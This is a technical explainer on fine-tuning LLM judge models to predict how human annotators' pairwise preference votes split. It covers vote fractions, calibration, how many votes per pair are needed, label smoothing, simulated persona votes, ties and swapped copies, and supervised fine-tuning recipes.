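# Fine-tuning judge models to predict how annotators' votes split

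## What the judge is trained to predict

A judge model, or autorater, is a language model that assesses text written by other language models. In pairwise judging, it reads a prompt and two responses, A and B, and outputs which response is better. Developers turned to judges mainly because of cost. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) notes that people give good judgments, but human evaluation is expensive and hard to scale. A survey, *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), lists evaluation, training and dataset construction as the main uses of judges. For dataset construction, *DKL* (2026) used a Llama model to score question-and-answer items from 1 to 10 and kept only those that scored 10, which cut one test set from 2,269 items to 1,554. For evaluation, it used a second Llama model to grade the answers in all of its experiments. In training, a judge's verdicts can serve as the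 reward for another model, so if the judge is wrong about what people prefer, the other model can learn the same error.

Most judges give a single verdict. *FairJudge* (2026) describes the usual set-up as a deterministic mapping from an input to one score, label or preference. The human data also tend to contain one verdict per item. Several annotators may vote on a pair (one prompt with its two responses), but developers then keep only the majority choice. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this step standard for reward models, which are closely related to judges and give each response a numerical score. Validation often works the same way. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) describes how evaluators collect several human ratings per item and merge them into one "gold label".

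Such judges pick a winner whether or not people agree on one. Zhang and colleagues ran an existing judge prompt on two datasets and counted how often the judge named a winner instead of a tie. On MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, it named a winner for 73.1% of the pairs where annotators agreed on a preference and 73.8% of the pairs where they were divided. On HelpSteer2 the figures were 64.6% and 57.3%, a modest difference in the right direction.

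### One pair, ten votes

When annotators compare responses A and B, the vote fraction p̂ = k/m is the share of the m collected votes that went to B. If seven of ten annotators vote for B, p̂ = 0.7. The population preference p* is the probability that a randomly drawn member of the target population prefers B, which nobody observes directly. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) sets up the problem in these terms and assumes that the annotators are an independent random draw from the population. Under that assumption, p̂ equals p* on average, with variance p*(1 − p*)/m. If p* is 0.7, ten votes give a standard deviation of about 0.14, so p̂ is a fairly rough estimate of p*.

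A p* of 0.7 could mean that 70% of people firmly prefer B and 30% firmly prefer A, or that everybody wavers and each person would pick B seven times in ten. The definition averages over both kinds of variation, and one vote per annotator is not enough to distinguish them.

The 0.7 is a dense label, a vote fraction computed from several votes on the same pair. A sparse label is a single vote, recorded as 1 for B and 0 for A. If only one annotator had seen the example pair, its label would have been 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3. Any one sparse label is therefore far from p*, but sparse labels equal p* on average. With enough votes, the majority label for this pair is always 1, so averaging majority labels gives 1 instead of 0.7.

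### The basic measures

A language model produces text in small units called tokens, and it assigns a probability to each possible next token. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens of a target output more likely for a given input. For the example pair, winner-only training would use "B" as the target, while training on the vote fraction can use the text "0.7". A probability that the judge produces as text is called a written probability.

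The judge also assigns each answer a probability that it does not write down. Just before it outputs A or B, it computes a score for each token, z_A and z_B. The answer-token probability of B is e^(z_B) / (e^(z_A) + e^(z_B)). A printed "B" looks the same whether this probability was 0.55 or 0.99.

To compare a predicted split with an observed one, researchers often use KL divergence. For a vote fraction p̂ and a prediction q it is

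p̂ ln(p̂/q) + (1 − p̂) ln((1 − p̂)/(1 − q)),

which is zero when the two are equal and grows without limit as q approaches a certainty that the votes contradict.

Calibration is a property of many predictions taken together. A judge is calibrated if, among all the pairs to which it gives probability 0.7, B receives 70% of the votes, and the same holds for every other probability. A judge can be calibrated without predicting individual pairs well. Suppose half of all pairs have p* = 0.9 and the other half have p* = 0.5. A judge that reports 0.7 for every pair is perfectly calibrated, even though it doesn't distinguish the lopsided pairs from the even ones.

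A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting the true probability. One example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (0 or 1). *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) points out that the Brier score combines calibration with sharpness, the degree to which forecasts separate one case from another. It would therefore penalize a judge that always reports 0.7, since identical forecasts don't separate cases.

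### Why a winner-only judge loses

Suppose p* = 0.7 and the judge reports q. A random annotator votes for B with probability 0.7, which costs the judge (1 − q)², and for A with probability 0.3, which costs q². The expected squared error is

0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q² = (q − 0.7)² + 0.21.

The 0.21 is p*(1 − p*). No judge can remove it, because individual votes vary. The rest depends on the report:

| Judge's report q | Expected squared error | KL divergence from 0.7 |
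|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | infinite |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.30 | infinite |

On the example pair, a judge that answers 1 names the correct majority winner, but its expected error is 0.30, against 0.21 for a judge that answers 0.7. A judge that reports 0.5 for everything also does better than the one that answers 1, both here and on any other pair where the majority is smaller than 75%. Compared with reporting the true split, naming the winner outright adds the square of the minority's share to the expected error, which is 0.09 for the example pair, 0.25 for an even split, and 0.0025 when 95% of people agree. Li and colleagues show more generally that a judge restricted to 0 and 1 is strictly worse than one reporting p* under any strictly proper scoring rule, as long as some pairs divide people.

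A judge that predicts only the majority winner is good enough for picking the winner of a single pair, since reports of 0.7 and 1 both point to B. It is worse for averaging over many pairs. If one model's responses win 70% of the votes on each of 100 pairs, a judge that always names the majority winner puts that model's win rate at 100% rather than 70%.

### Disagreement as signal and as error

The argument so far assumes that the annotators meant their three votes for A. Those votes might be mistakes, in which case the 0.7 measures how careful the annotators were and is hardly worth training a judge to predict.

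That is the older view, and it has a well-developed statistical model that treats votes as noisy readings of the truth. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) considers patient records, where observers make errors of measurement, and shows how to estimate each observer's error rate even when the true answer is unavailable. In the model, as described in the user's guide to Stan, a statistical programming language, every item has one true category, and every annotator has a personal set of probabilities for what they will answer given that category.

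The two views lead to different conclusions from the same ten votes. For simplicity, we can assume that A and B are equally likely to be the truly better response and that every annotator picks the better one 70% of the time. Seven votes for B and three for A then give odds of (0.7/0.3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, that B is better, which is a probability of 0.97. Seventy votes to thirty would make it practically certain. If the votes are instead a sample of people's preferences, both splits give an estimate that 70% of people prefer B, and the larger sample only makes that estimate more precise.

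Which view is right is partly an empirical question, and the best evidence comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), Pavlick and Kwiatkowski asked 50 people to rate each of about 500 items on a sliding scale, and dropped raters whose answers correlated poorly with everyone else's. For each item, they held back ten ratings and fitted two models to the rest. The first was a single bell curve, as one true answer plus random error should produce, and the second could have several peaks. Where the two models differed, the second nearly always predicted the held-back ratings better, and 20% of items had a substantial second peak. One of those items depended on whether "swatting" something has to be forceful. Most items, however, showed a consensus.

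Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether raters disagreed because they had too little context, and found that the variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 with single words to 0.56 with a whole paragraph. They treat this result as exploratory, since longer texts are also harder to judge.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected far more votes for *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, has 100 new votes on each of 4,645 items from three existing datasets. Annotators had to pass an entry test, and the researchers kept checking them against items with near-unanimous answers. The new majority differed from the old label on 10.64% of the αNLI items, 24.97% of the SNLI items and 31.77% of the MNLI items. The SNLI and MNLI figures are high because the researchers chose items from those datasets on which only three of the five original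 annotators had agreed. The changed labels make up 3.78% of the full SNLI development set and 5.08% of the full MNLI development set. The αNLI figure covers a whole development set, but each old label came from a single annotator.

A label can change when more people vote, even if most of them agree. In one SNLI item, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the question is whether she is listening to music. Three of the original five annotators thought this followed, but 93 of the 100 new ones thought it might or might not be true, so the original five were an unrepresentative sample. In another item, somebody glides along under a huge parachute, and the question is whether they are falling to safety. Three of the original five again said yes, but the 100 new votes split exactly in half, so people really do disagree about this item and more votes could not settle it.

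Repeating the annotation with new people gives better evidence that vote splits are stable. Nie and colleagues had a separate panel cast another 100 votes on each of 200 items from each dataset. The KL divergence between the two panels was about 0.04, compared with 0.36 to 0.55 for a uniform guess over the options. The majority label was less stable than the split, and the two panels agreed on it for only 86% of the MNLI items.

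Kohli (2026) used the same data in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* to test label smoothing, an alternative that needs no extra votes. It adds the same small amount of uncertainty to every winner label. The correlation between a classifier's uncertainty and human disagreement never exceeded 0.49 across five strengths of smoothing, but training on the real vote distributions raised it to 0.64. The votes evidently contain information about which items divide people that label smoothing cannot supply.

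There is less evidence on preferences between two chatbot responses than on inference. Zhang and colleagues found divided votes on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, after excluding cases where the annotators expressed only ties or slight preferences. They then read samples of the divided pairs and classified the causes, allowing several per pair. Differences in length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. (In one pair, the answers to whether gold or silver makes the better gift were 356 and 53 words long.) Unclear prompts played a part in 20% and 22%, and errors in the responses in 14% and 24%. These results support the view that most of the disagreement comes from taste. But the researchers inferred the causes from the text and did not poll a second panel, so they did not test whether the splits would repeat.

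Each view fits a different kind of pair. If the prompt asks for a working program and only one response runs, the votes for the other are mistakes. Dawid and Skene's model is then the right tool, and the target for a seven-to-three pair should be close to 1, or close to 0 if a check shows that the seven overlooked a bug. If the responses differ in length, tone or their reading of a vague prompt, there is no correct winner to infer, and the target should be 0.7. Ordinary preference data contain both kinds of difference, sometimes within one pair. It seems sensible to use verified labels for checkable questions and vote fractions for the rest, after screening out careless annotators as both inference studies did.

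### Where the method came from

Training on vote fractions began with classifiers. In *Soft Label Memorization-Generalization for Natural Language Inference*, Lalor, Wu and Yu (2017) took 180 inference items with 1,000 crowd labels each, converted the labels into proportions ("soft labels") and fine-tuned neural networks on them. They explicitly departed from Dawid and Skene's assumption about noise, but still aimed for higher accuracy on single labels. *Distributed NLI* (Zhou, Nie and Bansal, 2022) made the distribution of human judgments the prediction target.

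A language model can write its prediction as a number, instead of having a fixed output for each class as a classifier does. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to write its confidence in its own answers to about 10,000 arithmetic questions. The target was a percentage such as "61%", calculated from how often GPT-3 was right on questions of that type. On new questions with several correct answers, the written confidences had a squared error of 0.220, against 0.374 for the probabilities that GPT-3 gave to its answers before this training. On multiplication and division, the written confidences did worse, with an error of 0.155 against 0.104.

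Li and colleagues combined these two lines of work for judges. Their judge still writes a number, but it predicts the share of annotators who prefer B instead of how often a model is right. For dense labels, they used SFT on the vote fraction. For sparse labels, they used reinforcement learning, with a reward that scores the judge's number against the single vote using a proper scoring rule. Gemini-2.5-Flash, a Google model, simulated the training votes by playing a range of personas, from a safety advocate to an everyday user.

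## Collecting the votes: whose, and how many per pair

The population preference p* depends on the population as well as on the pair. Suppose a medical chatbot can answer a question about a rash with a technical response A or a plain response B, and 80% of patients but only 30% of doctors prefer B. Then p* is 0.8 for patients, 0.3 for doctors and 0.55 for an even mixture. Each number is right for its own group, so a developer has to choose a target population before paying for votes. The product's users are the obvious choice for a judge that will compare versions of a product. Experts make more sense when users can't tell which response is correct. Li and colleagues leave the choice open and present their method as a way to fit a judge to any given preference distribution.

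### The sampling assumption

The vote fraction p̂ equals p* on average only if the annotators are an independent random draw from the target population. Annotation projects often don't select annotators this way.

The most serious departure is recruiting from the wrong population. If the rash question goes to a pool that is 90% patients, p̂ settles near 0.75, even if the developer wanted the 0.55 that an even mixture would give. Collecting more votes makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this bias. A developer who knows each annotator's group can correct for it by computing a vote fraction within each group and averaging the fractions with the target weights, as long as every group has some votes.

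Repeated votes from the same annotator are less informative than they look. If an annotator with a firm preference votes ten times, the votes will be identical and contain no more information about the population than one vote.

When one small team labels the whole dataset, the judge can learn the team's tastes as if they were the population's. If four people vote on every pair and three of them happen to like long answers, p̂ will usually be too high for the longer response. Training on thousands of pairs partly cancels independent errors, but not a bias that runs in the same direction on almost every pair.

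### How precise a vote fraction is

When the assumption holds, the size of the random error is easy to derive. A single vote y is 1 with probability p* and 0 otherwise. Because y² = y, the average of y² is also p*, and the variance of one vote is p* − p*² = p*(1 − p*). Variances of independent votes add, so the total of m votes has variance m·p*(1 − p*). Dividing the total by m to get a fraction divides the variance by m²:

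Var(p̂) = p*(1 − p*)/m.

The standard error, the typical distance between p̂ and p*, is the square root of this. It is largest for evenly divided pairs.

| Votes per pair | Standard error at p* = 0.5 | Standard error at p* = 0.9 | Chance that an evenly divided pair looks unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 6% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.2% |
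| 20 | 0.11 | 0.07 | under 0.001% |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.04 | under 0.001% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.03 | under 0.001% |

With three votes, p̂ can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and one in four evenly divided pairs will look unanimous. If p* is 0.7, the majority of three votes will also pick the wrong winner about 22% of the time. Ten votes solve most of these problems, but they still can't reliably distinguish a pair with p* = 0.5 from one with p* = 0.65. More precision is expensive, because halving the standard error takes four times as many votes.

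If the votes on a pair are correlated, they contain less information. With an average correlation of ρ between any two votes, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, so m votes are worth only

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Even a ρ of 0.1 reduces ten votes to about five, and no number of votes can then be worth more than 1/ρ, which is ten.

### How many votes a model needs

The table describes one pair at a time. A model trained on thousands of pairs can average over some of the noise, so it may need fewer votes per pair than the standard errors suggest. Kohli measured how many votes such a model needs, using the 3,113 ChaosNLI items that have three possible labels and 100 votes each.

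Kohli trained a small classifier, DeBERTa-v3-base, on 2,179 of the items and tested it on 467 others. For every training item, Kohli drew a random subsample of 3, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 votes and used its proportions as the target. Five random draws of votes and five random seeds for the model gave 25 runs at each size. All test comparisons used the full 100 votes.

Kohli scored the models by KL divergence and by entropy correlation. The entropy of a split measures how even it is. For two options, where p is the share of votes for one of them, it is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 0 when everybody agrees, 0.88 for a split of seven to three and 1 for an even split. Entropy correlation is the Pearson correlation, across items, between the entropy of the model's prediction and the entropy of the human votes, so it measures how well the model predicts which items divide people. A model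 can score well even if all its probabilities are somewhat too confident, provided that it is least confident about the items that people disagree on most.

| Votes per training item | KL divergence | Share of KL gain | Entropy correlation | Share of correlation gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label only | 0.232 | 0% | 0.482 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.154 | 81% | 0.569 | 51% |
| 5 | 0.149 | 85% | 0.588 | 62% |
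| 10 | 0.144 | 91% | 0.608 | 74% |
| 20 | 0.140 | 94% | 0.633 | 89% |
| 50 | 0.137 | 98% | 0.648 | 98% |
| 100 | 0.135 | 100% | 0.652 | 100% |

Training on three votes achieved 81% of the improvement in KL divergence that came from training on all 100 votes instead of majority labels, but only 51% of the improvement in entropy correlation. With ten votes, the shares were 91% and 74%. The difference between the two shares was still statistically significant at 20 votes but had disappeared by 50.

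Kohli explains that KL divergence depends mostly on the probability of the most popular label, which a few votes estimate fairly well, while entropy depends on the whole split. Entropy targets computed from three votes have a correlation of only 0.44 with the entropy of all 100 votes on the same item, compared with 0.74 for ten votes and 0.85 for twenty.

The pattern held for a larger classifier, RoBERTa-large, where three votes captured 86% of the gain in KL divergence and 54% of the gain in entropy correlation. It also held on DICES-990, a set of 990 conversations with chatbots that at least 58 people each rated as safe or unsafe. Three votes captured 90% of the gain in KL divergence and 62% of the gain in entropy correlation on this set, ten captured 96% and 83%, and twenty captured 97% and 90%. DICES is closer to pairwise judging because it has only two options. With three votes, the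 entropy of a two-option target can only be 0 for a unanimous item or 0.92 for any other, so the target can't distinguish a mild disagreement from an even split.

The percentage of improvement can make a few votes look better than they are, because majority labels perform so poorly to begin with. On DICES, the KL divergence was 0.323 with majority labels, 0.082 with three votes and 0.054 with all 58. Three votes achieved 90% of the improvement, but their error was still about 50% higher than with the full set. Kohli calls the DICES result exploratory because the two datasets differ in many ways besides the task, including size and label balance.

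### Why label smoothing is no substitute

If a few votes are enough to get most of the gain in KL divergence, a developer could try to get it with no extra votes by using label smoothing. This replaces the winner's label with (1 − α) + α/K, where K is the number of options and α sets the strength of the smoothing. For a pair of responses and α = 0.3, every winner gets a target of 0.85, whether the annotators were unanimous or almost evenly divided.

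Kohli tried five strengths. The best reduced KL divergence from 0.226 to 0.175, while training on the full vote splits reduced it to 0.136. The improvement came from making every prediction less extreme. To see where it went wrong, Kohli sorted the test items into three groups by how much people disagreed:

| Training target | KL, least disagreement | KL, middle group | KL, most disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
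| Majority label | 0.158 | 0.222 | 0.299 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.3 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.5 | 0.265 | 0.196 | 0.143 |
| Full vote split | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.167 |

The strongest smoothing beat real votes on the most divisive items, but it more than doubled the error on the clear ones. Temperature scaling after training, which also applies one correction to every item, didn't solve this either. With it, the best smoothed model had a KL divergence of 0.161 and an entropy correlation of 0.494.

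Even three real votes did better than that, with 0.154 and 0.569. (These figures come from separate experiments, whose majority-label baselines differed slightly.) To check that the advantage of real votes wasn't specific to the annotators in the training data, Kohli also built targets from 80 of the 100 annotators and tested against the other 20. The entropy correlation was 0.577 for vote splits and at most 0.417 for smoothing.

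### From classifiers to judges

Kohli's two models are classifiers of 86 million and 355 million parameters with a fixed output for each label, not generative judges that write a number, and neither task involves choosing the better of two responses. Kohli expects the general pattern to carry over to other settings, but not the exact thresholds. The experiment used all 100 votes on each validation item to decide when to stop training, so a project with only ten votes per item throughout might gain less than the table shows. It also kept the number of items fixed, so it doesn't show whether the money for extra votes would be better spent on extra pairs. A later section takes up that question.

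An older result gives a similar number. Lalor and colleagues took the 1,000 labels on each of their inference items and added annotators one at a time to see how quickly the label proportions approached the final ones. With 15 or 20 labels, the average KL divergence from the full distribution was very low. They then retrained one of their networks ten times with 20 random annotators per item, and its average accuracy was 76.9%, against 76.7% with all 1,000. The KL divergence is the more useful finding, because the same network also reached 76.7% when trained on the original single labels, so accuracy would not have revealed any harm from having fewer annotators.

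About ten votes per pair seems a reasonable starting point for training a judge to predict the split. Twenty or more would be safer for finding the pairs that divide people, for example to send them to human reviewers. Adding a small constant to each vote count before computing the fraction can somewhat reduce the number of votes needed, as a later section explains.

### Which datasets have enough votes

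Few public datasets reach these numbers, and those that do mostly concern single texts instead of pairs of responses. ChaosNLI and DICES are two of them. Another is a set of 1,000 online comments that people rated for toxicity, which *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) takes from the Civil Comments data. *Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) uses BABE, a collection of news sentences with five votes each on whether the sentence states facts or the writer's opinion.

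Datasets of chatbot responses, such as MultiPref, have fewer votes per pair. The PandaLM test set, which Li and colleagues used to compare their judges with people, has votes from three experts on each of about 1,000 pairs. HelpSteer2 has several annotators' judgments of how helpful responses are, and HelpSteer3 includes preferences between answers to coding questions. *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) used both among 14 benchmarks with several individual annotations per item.

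| Dataset | What people judged | Votes per item |
|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 100 |
| DICES-990 | Safety of chatbot conversations | About 70, at least 58 |
| Civil Comments subset | Toxicity of online comments | Median 67, at least 50 |
| BABE | Fact or opinion in news sentences | 5 |
| MultiPref | Which of two responses is better | 4 |
| PandaLM test set | Which of two responses is better | 3 |

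None of the pairwise datasets here comes close to ten votes per pair. They can still provide training labels, because errors partly cancel over many pairs, but they are unreliable for checking a predicted split on any single pair. With three votes, the observed fraction for an evenly divided pair is typically off by 0.29.

Preference data may also be harder to learn from than the datasets with many votes. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained two small classifiers to predict the fraction of positive votes in several datasets and evaluated them only on items with more than three annotations. They then correlated the predicted variance, p(1 − p), with the variance of the actual votes, a measure similar to Kohli's entropy correlation. The correlation was 0.43 for one classifier and 0.55 for the other on a corpus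 of possible hate speech, but only 0.003 and 0.020 on HelpSteer2, so the classifiers had learned essentially nothing about which HelpSteer2 comparisons divide people.

The shortage of votes probably explains part of this, since a variance computed from four or five votes is very noisy. It can't explain all of it, because the hate speech data had passed the same filter. The HelpSteer2 splits also contain some signal, since large language models that Ni and colleagues prompted without any training on the votes reached correlations of up to 0.23. Kohli's numbers for inference may therefore be optimistic for chatbot preferences, where no comparable experiment exists.

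### Votes from a language model

Li and colleagues also found that most existing datasets had too few votes per pair. They wanted ten votes on each of several thousand pairs, so they simulated the annotators. Their pairs came from JudgeLM, a collection of prompts with responses from 11 open-source models. For each vote, they gave the prompt and both responses to Gemini-2.5-Flash and asked for a single letter, A or B. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to 1.0 so that the answers could vary.

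Each request also gave Gemini one of seven personas, chosen at random. Six are a technical specialist, a safety and privacy advocate, an empathetic communicator, a champion of concision, a seeker of nuance and depth, and a critic of creative writing. The seventh, an everyday user, has four times the weight of any other. If Li and colleagues applied the weights as listed, the everyday user accounted for 40% of the votes on average and each specialist for 10%. All seven personas received roughly the same basic criteria, such as helpfulness, relevance and accuracy, and each specialist received one additional quality to consider. In total, Gemini cast about 110,000 votes: ten on each of 5,000 training pairs, one on each of 50,000 others, and ten on each of 1,000 evaluation pairs.

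The votes come from Gemini-2.5-Flash, prompted to act as seven personas: an "everyday user" and six specialists. For each pair, p* is a weighted average of the personas' probabilities of voting for B, with a weight of 0.4 for the everyday user and 0.1 for each specialist. Li and colleagues chose these weights themselves and didn't estimate them from any group of real people. A different set of personas would give a different p*.

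For this artificial population the sampling assumption holds very well, better than in most human annotation. The personas are random draws, no vote influences another, and the variance formula applies. The trouble starts when somebody reads the vote fraction as an estimate of what people prefer. If p_G is Gemini's own p* for a pair and p_H is the human one, the expected squared error of m Gemini votes as an estimate of p_H is

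p_G(1 − p_G)/m + (p_G − p_H)².

More votes shrink the first term but not the second. For example, if p_H is 0.7 and p_G is 0.9, ten Gemini votes have an expected squared error of 0.009 + 0.040 = 0.049. Votes from m people have an expected squared error of 0.21/m, so about four people would do as well as the ten Gemini votes, and five or six would do as well as a million. Model votes are correlated in the sense that, as estimates of human opinion, they are all wrong in the same direction on the same pair.

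### Do model votes reproduce human disagreement?

Li, Yu and Li measured the size of that second term for a much more varied panel of 32 language models. Each model labelled 1,000 items from each of the three parts of ChaosNLI, at temperature 0 and without personas. The researchers compared the panel's vote shares with the 100 human votes on each item, and calculated how many randomly chosen people would have produced the same average squared error.

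The 32 models were worth 2.3 people on the MNLI items, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on αNLI. Adding an unlimited number of models like those already in the panel would raise these figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. A slightly different panel of 32 was worth about 1.5 people on the toxicity comments. A fixed correction would not help much, because the panel's average lean towards particular labels made up only 11% of the squared error on MNLI, 5% on SNLI and 0.1% on αNLI. The rest varied from item to item.

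Two other studies from 2026 measured how often models make the same mistakes, and used the formula above to convert the average correlation into a number of independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between nine judges, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole set. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which includes tests on pairs of chatbot responses, ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Both studies count a vote as an error when it differs from a single reference answer, so they show that models err together but don't directly measure how well a panel matches a human split.

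Li and colleagues collected all their votes from one model, so their method, more than the others, depends on whether different instructions make a model's votes more independent. The evidence is discouraging. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, used 21 combinations of model and prompt. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so changing the prompt added little independence compared with changing the family. At a correlation of 0.53, even an unlimited number of votes is worth fewer than two independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* also reports that changing the prompt style, model family or training seed did not eliminate shared errors.

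Personas are a stronger intervention than a reworded prompt, but their record is mixed. *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (2025) compared the labels of eight personas, all played by Llama 2, with those of eight human annotators on a dataset about abusive messages to chatbots. Two personas resembled one or more of the annotators to some degree, and the other six matched none of them. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), reviewing earlier work, reports that models given diverse personas still struggle to respond as diversely as people do. The personas in the Llama 2 study had demographic profiles, such as "female, white, British", while those of Li and colleagues have different priorities. Asking one persona to penalize length and another to reward depth may well split the votes more than changing the persona's nationality would. No study has tested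 whether it splits them on the same pairs that divide people.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that different models disagree with one another much more on texts that also divide human coders. A panel of models can therefore help locate contested items, even if its vote shares are inaccurate. This may not hold for one model sampled ten times.

Ni and colleagues compared two ways of using a model to predict the human split. In one, they drew ten answers from the model and used the share that were positive. In the other, they asked the model what proportion of annotators would answer positively. The stated proportion was closer to the human split in 92.5% of 120 matched settings, and in 98.3% on items where people strongly disagreed. Sampling was better at predicting the majority label. The comparison somewhat disadvantages sampling, because the sampling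 prompt asked for the most likely human label, which makes the model less likely to give the minority's answer. The prompt also used no personas. Still, the results suggest that a developer who wants a language model's estimate of a human split should ask for the split instead of simulating voters.

Models trained to reason with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers were worse than ordinary chat models at predicting how annotators' votes split on the most divisive items, winning only 18% of the matched comparisons. In the sample of outputs that Ni and colleagues read, the reasoning models usually assumed that everyone would apply the annotation guidelines the same way.

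Wang and Li also found that probabilities hold information that is lost in single labels. They asked three models for the probability of each category and measured the distance from the human split using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on KL divergence. On BABE, the distance was between 0.130 and 0.162 for the probabilities, and between 0.259 and 0.303 when the researchers kept only each model's top category.

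Gemini's votes are good for testing whether a training method can fit a judge to a given distribution, because their distribution is well defined and cheap to sample. They are weak evidence of how people would split. A developer who wants to train on model votes should first collect human votes on a few hundred pairs and calculate how many human votes per pair would estimate the split as accurately as the model's votes do, allowing for noise in the human votes. If the answer is two or three, three human votes per pair would be as informative as any number of simulated ones.

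### Ties and swapped copies

The definition of p* assumes that every annotator chooses A or B, but many annotation forms also allow a tie, so the developer has to decide how to count ties. Suppose four people vote for B, two for A and four for a tie. Dropping the ties gives 4/6, or 0.67, which describes only the people who had a preference. Counting each tie as half a vote for either side gives 0.6, which includes everyone. However, this second method gives 0.5 both to a pair that everyone calls a tie and to a pair that divides people evenly between firm preferences for A and B. Keeping the original counts preserves this difference, which makes them useful to have even if the judge trains on a single number.

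Li and colleagues kept ties out of the individual votes by making Gemini choose a letter. In their evaluation, the majority outcome can still be A, B or a tie, and they leave tied pairs out of their calibration measures. The chance of a tie depends on the number of votes. If each vote is equally likely to go to A or B, the chance is about 25% with ten votes and zero with three.

The last step before training is to add a copy of each pair with the two responses exchanged and the label reversed, as Li and colleagues do. Judges tend to favour a response because of its place in the prompt, and a training set in which B wins more often than A would reinforce this bias. If seven of ten votes went to B, the original has the target 0.7 and the copy has 1 − p̂ = 0.3. A single vote of 1 becomes 0. The two targets always average 0.5, so position alone no longer predicts the label.

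The copy adds no information about what people prefer and doesn't count as an extra vote. Both versions of a pair should also be in the same set, either training or test, or the judge will be tested on pairs it has effectively seen.

Swapping can't correct votes that were affected by position. If annotators favour the response they see first, and all of them saw A first, p̂ is too low for B, and the swapped copy has the same error in reverse. These errors tend to cancel over many pairs in random order, but each pair's target stays wrong however many votes it has. Showing half of the annotators B first removes most of the error at no extra cost. The same applies to votes from a language model, which can also have a position bias.

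## Training the judge to write the fraction as text

Once a developer has vote fractions for several thousand pairs, the simplest way to train a judge is supervised fine-tuning on the fractions written as text, as Li and colleagues did with their dense labels.

### The recipe

The prompt contains the question and both responses, and asks for the probability that response B is better. In the prompt's scale, 0.0 means response A is clearly better, 1.0 means B is clearly better, and 0.5 means the two are of similar quality. The judge must answer with a single number between an opening and a closing tag, and nothing else. The prompt doesn't mention annotators, so the judge can learn only from the training targets that the number stands for a share of votes.

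When B gets seven of a pair's ten votes, the target is the text "0.7" between the tags. With ten votes, there are eleven possible targets, from "0.0" to "1.0". The format should be the same throughout the dataset, because "0.7" and "0.70" are different strings to a language model.

Training minimizes the standard token-level loss,

L = −Σₜ ln P(τₜ | x, τ₁, …, τₜ₋₁),

where x is the prompt with the pair, τₜ is the t-th token of the target, and P is the probability that the judge gives to this token after the prompt and all the earlier target tokens. Suppose the judge's vocabulary splits "0.7" into the three tokens "0", "." and "7", and the judge gives them probabilities of 0.9, 1 and 0.4. The loss on the number is then −ln 0.9 − ln 1 − ln 0.4 = 1.02. This equals −ln 0.36, where 0.36 is the probability of writing the whole string. The tags are identical in every target, so the judge soon predicts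 them almost perfectly, and nearly all of the remaining loss comes from the digits.

When the trained judge is in use, a program finds the tags by string matching and converts the text between them into a number.

| Setting | Choice of Li and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Starting models | Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, both already trained to follow instructions |
| Weights updated | All |
| Data | 5,000 pairs with ten votes each, plus swapped copies |
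| Passes through the data | 3 |
| Batch size | 32 |
| Learning rate | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Optimizer | AdamW, weight decay 0.1 |
| Maximum length | 2,048 tokens |

With the swapped copies there are 10,000 examples, so the whole run takes only about 940 updates.

Li and colleagues give two reasons for having the judge write its prediction as text. A judge that writes text can also write out its reasoning, which a separate numerical output layer would not allow. A written number also needs only one decoding pass, whereas their sampling baseline asks the judge for a verdict 10 or 30 times and counts the answers. The second reason favors text only over sampling, since the answer-token probability is also available after a single pass. Text also works for users who can't see the model's internal probabilities, as is often the case with commercial models.

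### Rationales that start from the answer

In another version of the method, the judge writes its reasoning before the number. This requires examples of good reasoning, which Li and colleagues took from Gemini-2.5-Flash, the model that had also produced the votes. They gave Gemini the vote fraction for a pair and had it write a rationale to match. The target is the rationale followed by the number, and the token-level loss applies to all of it. If the rationale has 300 tokens and the number has three, about 99% of the tokens the judge learns to predict are reasoning.

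Each fraction combines ten votes from different personas, so no single line of thought led to it. Gemini therefore wrote the rationale for a fraction such as 0.7 afterwards, to fit the total.

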